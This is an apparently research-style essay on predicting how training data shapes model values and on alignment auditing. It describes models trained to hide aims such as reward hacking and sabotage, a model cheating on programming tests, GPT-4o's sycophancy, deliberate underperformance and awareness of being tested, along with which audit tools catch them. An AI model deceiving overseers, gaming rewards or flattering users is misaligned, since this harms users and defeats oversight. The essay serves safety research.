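In emergent misalignment, the unwanted content is visible in the training data, but its effects spread further than expected. Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Nief and colleagues, found that training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misaligned in general. Later studies found the effect in models of several families and sizes. In a related experiment with harmless data, models trained on outdated bird names from the 19th century sometimes behaved as if it were still that century.

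"Code with security flaws" accurately describes the first dataset, and "old bird names" the second, but a reader could not predict the result from either description. The model has apparently learned something about the kind of author who would write such text, though this is only one interpretation of the experiments.

The 2026 research post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares three datasets that produce emergent misalignment, on finance, medicine and sport. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each and then ranked the values that its answers expressed. The three rankings were similar. When the researchers projected the original model's representations of the datasets onto the two directions that best separated the values, all three lay along nearly the same line. So the model seems to have represented something that the datasets share, even though their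 subjects differ.

### Predicting a model's values from its data

These results suggest that a good prediction must account for the model as well as the text. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task as estimating, before training, whether a dataset will cause unintended behaviour in a particular model. It claims that neither leading language models nor human annotators can effectively identify the relevant signals by reading the data.

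Persona vectors, a method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, use the model's own activations. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. To screen a training example, one computes

projection difference = v · [h(training response) − h(model's own response)],

where v is the persona vector and h is the model's activation vector for a response to the same prompt. If the training response lies at 2.1 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own response lies at 0.6, the difference is 1.5, and training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. A sycophantic example has little effect by this measure if the model would already have answered in the same way.

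*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says this measure flags examples that ordinary filters based on language models miss, but gives no accuracy figures. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* notes that almost any dataset might have a positive projection on a given direction, because the direction can contain a generic component. To interpret a score, a developer would first have to train the same model on several other datasets and see how their scores relate to the results.

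The post avoids this by predicting a ranking of 265 values, from those that will gain most from training to those that will lose most. To measure the actual changes, the researchers used 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other, and had a language model judge which value each answer favoured. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which the values compete. For each dataset, they predicted the changes from the model's activations, the gradients of the training loss, and text embeddings from a separate model.

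The predicted and actual rankings were usually positively correlated. Activations predicted the rankings better for DPO, and embeddings predicted them better for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Activations can be necessary, as they were for a dataset of buggy code that weakened some safety-related values when a model was trained on it. The embeddings, which represented only ordinary programming text, failed to predict this change, while the activations predicted it moderately well.

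The researchers nevertheless call their results "somewhat inconclusive", partly because the answers that best expressed many of the values were refusals. A model that refused more often would appear to gain all of these values together. The researchers built a second test without refusals, but the changes were still correlated. The method may therefore mostly predict whether a model will become more or less cautious, which is useful but much less than predicting 265 separate changes. It also doesn't predict how large the changes will be. For instance, it didn't predict that the Llama models trained on finance, medicine and sport would become so openly misaligned.

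In one case, the researchers trained Olmo, an open language model, on the harmlessness half of hh-rlhf. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Olmo instead became less safe, because its own answers had been much safer than either response. Suppose Olmo's own answer scores 5 for safety, the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1. The choice favours safety by 1 point, but imitating the chosen response would lower the model's safety by 3. A list of the preferences expressed in this dataset would correctly include harmlessness, but it would still mislead a developer about the effect of training on the data.

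When the researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs with the labels swapped, its values changed more than with the original labels, and they shifted towards more refusals. They conclude that it was easier to push Olmo towards the caution it had already learned in earlier training than away from it. The effect of an intervention such as Movva and colleagues' reversed refusal labels may therefore depend on the model being trained.

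Knowing which examples encouraged a behaviour is not enough to predict it. After DPO, Olmo began to validate the beliefs of a user who showed signs of psychosis. One method scores each training pair by its influence. The highest-scoring pair rewarded a response that did not refuse, while the lowest-scoring pair rewarded a refusal. The scores do not explain why the first kind of pair had the stronger effect.

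### Predicting which features will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, report the most accurate predictions. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on Dolci, a public collection of training data from the developers of Olmo. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and grouped features that tended to be active together. They then calculated whether each group was more active in the chosen or the rejected responses in Dolci's preference pairs. Finally, they trained the model on those pairs with DPO and measured how much each group's activity changed between the model's answers to the dataset's prompts before and after training.

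The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). The method also flagged some pairs as rewarding compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on a safety test. In one example, the original model refused a request and redirected the user, while the trained model largely complied and added disclaimers. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also found that Olmo became less safe during DPO, so the effect is not specific to one model or one way of measuring it.

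The 90% can't be compared directly with the weaker correlations for values. Bhalla and colleagues tested the model on prompts from the same dataset and measured the change with the same features that produced the prediction. This is a fair test of whether the model learns what the pairs reward, but predicting behaviour on unrelated requests, where emergent misalignment appears, is harder. The result also covers only one base model, so it doesn't show whether the same features would have predicted changes in a Gemma or Qwen model.

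Acting on such predictions provides a further check. If a feature drives an unwanted change, removing its influence should prevent the change. One way to do this is to replace the reward with

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ·s(x,y),

where s measures how strongly the response shows the feature and λ sets the size of the correction. For bold text, emoji and other formatting that the model had learned from Dolci, this correction brought the model's habits most of the way back to where they had been before DPO, generally without reducing its accuracy on other tasks. Removing the relevant tokens from training also worked well. How well either method worked depended considerably on how the researchers measured the formatting.

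Predictions were less accurate for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt. A second version of the method groups the prompts and then looks for features favoured within each group. Its predictions accounted for 58% of the variation. It still identified several odd habits that increased after training, such as agreeing with a user's speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the size of the groups, many of which contain only about 0.1% of the data. A preference that rare may change the model's behaviour too little to measure, or only in conversations that a general test would not include.

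## What reading preferences adds to an audit of behaviour

An audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has undesirable aims or behaviour. Most audits put the model in many situations and record what it does. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic had other models probe it in about 2,600 sessions, based on a largely handwritten list of about 1,300 scenarios, according to the model's system card (2026). Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only with a kind of user or request that wasn't tested. Reading the training data or the reward can suggest cases to add, though it cannot show what the model does.

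The suggestions are often wrong. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers read 64 datasets and predicted a behaviour that each one causes in a model trained on it. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%. Ye and colleagues were looking for effects that are hard to foresee, so people may do better with ordinary data. But an auditor's task is harder than this one, because an auditor starts without any candidate behaviours.

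Reading preferences has an advantage over testing behaviour because a model cannot react to being read, but may behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

Once someone has named a behaviour, testing for it is comparatively easy. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent that writes and runs a test for any behaviour a researcher specifies. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

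### From a suspicious feature to a test that could refute it

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability usually lost, probably because annotators had asked about something else. A developer who plans to train on these choices might worry that the model will learn to avoid the subject altogether. The possibilities lead to different predictions about how often the trained model will give environmental advice:

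| What the model learns | When the user asks about the environment | When the user asks about something else |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the subject | Less often | Less often |
| To avoid raising it unprompted | No change | Less often |
| Nothing about the subject | No change | No change |

To test them, the developer could train two copies of the same base model on the same pairs of responses. One copy learns from the annotators' labels. The other learns from the same labels, except that a coin flip replaces the label wherever the responses differ strongly on sustainability. This removes the preference without adding another, whereas reversing the labels, as Movva and colleagues did for refusals, would teach the opposite preference.

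Suppose both copies then answer 400 requests about the environment, such as how to reduce a website's emissions. If the copy trained on coin flips gives environmental advice in 90% of its answers and the other copy in 80%, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 15, which would support the worry. If the figures were 90% and 89%, the interval would be −3 to 5 points, and the developer could rule out a large effect.

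Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer should repeat both several times. Even training on neutral data slightly changes how often a model mentions a particular entity, so *From Data to Behavior* counts changes below a set threshold as no change. The paper's prediction method searches for the best scaling coefficient between 0 and 8. An auditor would need to fix such a setting before seeing the result, because a prediction that someone can adjust afterwards is much harder to refute.

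*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) uses a similar design. It starts with 481 pairs of responses to 356 prompts and keeps the pairs for which a rule-based method prefers one response. It then trains two copies of a policy on these pairs, one with the rule-based labels and one with labels from a language model. Since the responses are the same, a consistent difference between the two policies must come from the labels. However, the selection of pairs depended partly on the rule-based method, so the comparison may not apply to pairs for which that method has no clear preference.

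The developer's prediction could be wrong even if they read the data correctly. Olmo, for instance, became less safe after training on pairs in which the safer response was usually preferred, because its own answers had been safer than either response in the pairs.

### Searching for a hidden aim

To find out how well an audit works, researchers need a model whose fault they already know. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others, proposed auditing games for this purpose. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. In the paper's game, the model was trained to have and conceal an aim of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three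 of the four human teams found the aim.

Four attempts are too few to compare methods, and people cannot play the same game again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore had a language-model agent play the game, since it can start afresh each time. The agent could talk to the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use interpretability tools to examine the model's activations. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts.

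Bricken and colleagues describe the data search and the interpretability tools as key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Few people would think to test for this, so the run shows how internal evidence can suggest a test. The agent still needed the conversation to show that the model behaved this way.

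The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, so an auditor who pools attempts also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Bricken and colleagues had used the same game while developing the agent, and warn that its results in that game may not be representative.

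### Which tools helped in AuditBench

We can also learn little about audits in general from a single hidden aim. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, depend on the context.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to. One method trained them to imitate answers with the confession edited out. A stricter method, KTO, also penalised the original confessions.

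The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten predictions, and the researchers counted a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This is generous, since a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool:

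| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the conversation format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the auditor has begun. All three can reveal information that the model has learned not to disclose as an assistant. On average, they helped only when a second language model generated varied prompts for them.

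The most successful tools may work partly by recovering training data from the model. Text completion with generated prompts did best on models that had learned from documents, succeeding in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found it by chatting, but found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with user sampling, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. That detail came from the training conversations, so someone who could read them would have seen it directly. The agents in AuditBench could not read the training data, so the benchmark does not measure how much doing so would have helped.

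Tools that examine or change activations helped less. For models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For KTO-trained models, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder's features and in 1 of 16 without them. Text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

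### Why useful evidence did not always help

Some tools produced relevant evidence but did not improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The first of their three explanations is that agents underused the tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without generated prompts, the agent never tried it.

A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's results increased the number of runs in which the agent noticed a model deferring to mistaken users from 17 to 41 out of 64. But the agent explored less on its own, and the number of runs in which it found a concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

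Finally, the agent sometimes failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder had a closely related feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

Anyone who reads preference data could repeat this last failure. A list that includes "uses prose instead of lists" and "emphasises sustainability" may contain a clue to a problem, but someone still has to work out what the model might do as a result. However, AuditBench used one fairly small agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools.

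### Planted aims and ordinary training

These experiments may understate how hard real audits are. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely from ordinary training. Preference training on a large mixture of data is closer to the diffuse case.

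However, the researchers trained their models to hide the behaviour, which ordinary preference training does not deliberately do. The agent's success depended heavily on how they did this. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder method, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Nobody knows which of these is closer to a future model with an unwanted aim.

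Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. Three of their models had learned to sabotage the company without learning to conceal it, and two were benign. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The test was too small to give a precise detection rate, because even if the true rate were 40%, an auditor would still find all three about 6% of the time.

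A planted aim also tells the auditor when the search is finished. After ordinary training, an auditor does not know how many problems exist, or whether there are any. Even in AuditBench, the base model had habits of its own, and the agent could report these without getting credit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

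The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have contributed to the problem. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

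An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while user ratings score it 2 points above. The total difference in reward depends on the weights:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Advantage of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
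| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

If two changes each move 0.1 of the weight to user ratings, the frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. OpenAI has not published these weights, and some of its changes involved memory and fresher data, so the real mechanism may have been more complicated.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would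 add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because the tests and the signal both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained to win approval will also do well in a test that measures approval.

OpenAI does not report having analysed the ratings for preferences before using them. Such an analysis would probably have revealed part of the problem, since OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Thumbs ratings are harder to interpret than preference pairs because each one applies to a single answer and depends partly on the request, so an analyst would have to compare answers to similar requests. If OpenAI had trained a reward model on the ratings, the analyst could instead add flattery to existing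 answers and see whether their scores rose.

But the ratings alone would not have shown how sycophantic the model would become, because that also depended on the other signals, their weights and the base model. The ratings would mainly have given OpenAI a reason to measure sycophancy before release. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time without adding such a test to its process. Evidence from its own data might have made the test seem more urgent, or OpenAI might have ignored it, as it ignored the testers' doubts.

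### What laboratories report about their own training

The "Training data review" section of Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covers the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, not the preference data. Automated tools summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated how surprising or concerning each one was, and researchers read a selection. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. The cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 list similar reviews. Human preferences still play some part in training, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the company pays crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks.

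The Opus 4.8 card also describes how Anthropic traced unwanted behaviour to part of a model's training. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business run by the company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour, but it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating, so the removed training had also taught useful skills.

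This evidence comes from a real model rather than one with a planted fault, but the card does not describe a comparison in which only the business training changed, so the two versions may have differed in other ways that affected honesty. Retraining the same model with and without the business data, as in the sustainability example, would provide stronger evidence.

An audit of a reward should also check which text the reward function receives. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites a report by Anthropic that a technical error during the training of Claude Mythos exposed about 8% of chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and, according to the post, went unnoticed for a long time. Rewarding this text could teach a model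 to write reasoning that looks acceptable regardless of what it then does. Checking the reward function's inputs could reveal such an error, which a behavioural test would probably miss.

### Auditing without the data or the reward model

Outside auditors mostly test behaviour. UK AISI tested whether an early version of Opus 4.8 would sabotage safety research. AISI found no spontaneous attempts, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested limits what this result can show. In a cross-evaluation with OpenAI, Anthropic tested what models would do in difficult simulated situations, without trying to estimate how often such situations arise.

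Auditors may be unable to use even the simpler techniques in AuditBench on public versions of a model. Since Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users prefill part of an answer. Text completion and user sampling also require control over the format of the conversation, which ordinary chat products do not offer. Auditors may therefore need the developer's cooperation even for tools that do not use the model's weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which investigators with access only to inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

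Without the training data, an auditor can still compare two versions of a model. By giving GPT-4o the same requests before and after the April update, an auditor could have measured the increase in sycophancy, but could not have attributed it to the new reward signal until OpenAI disclosed the change. A reward inferred from the two versions' answers would describe how they differed, but many other rewards would fit the same answers.

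Auditors can also use what they learn from public preference datasets and open reward models to choose tests for a private model. If voters on a public site favour flattering answers, ratings from a chatbot's users may show the same tendency. This is a reason to test the private model for sycophancy but not evidence that it is sycophantic, because its developer may have filtered the data, added other signals or started from a different base model.

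Developers could help without publishing their data by disclosing who labelled the pairs, which models wrote the responses, and how much weight each reward signal received. They could also run an outside auditor's analysis on the private data and return only the results, such as the win rate for flattering answers, though the auditor would have to trust them to run it correctly.
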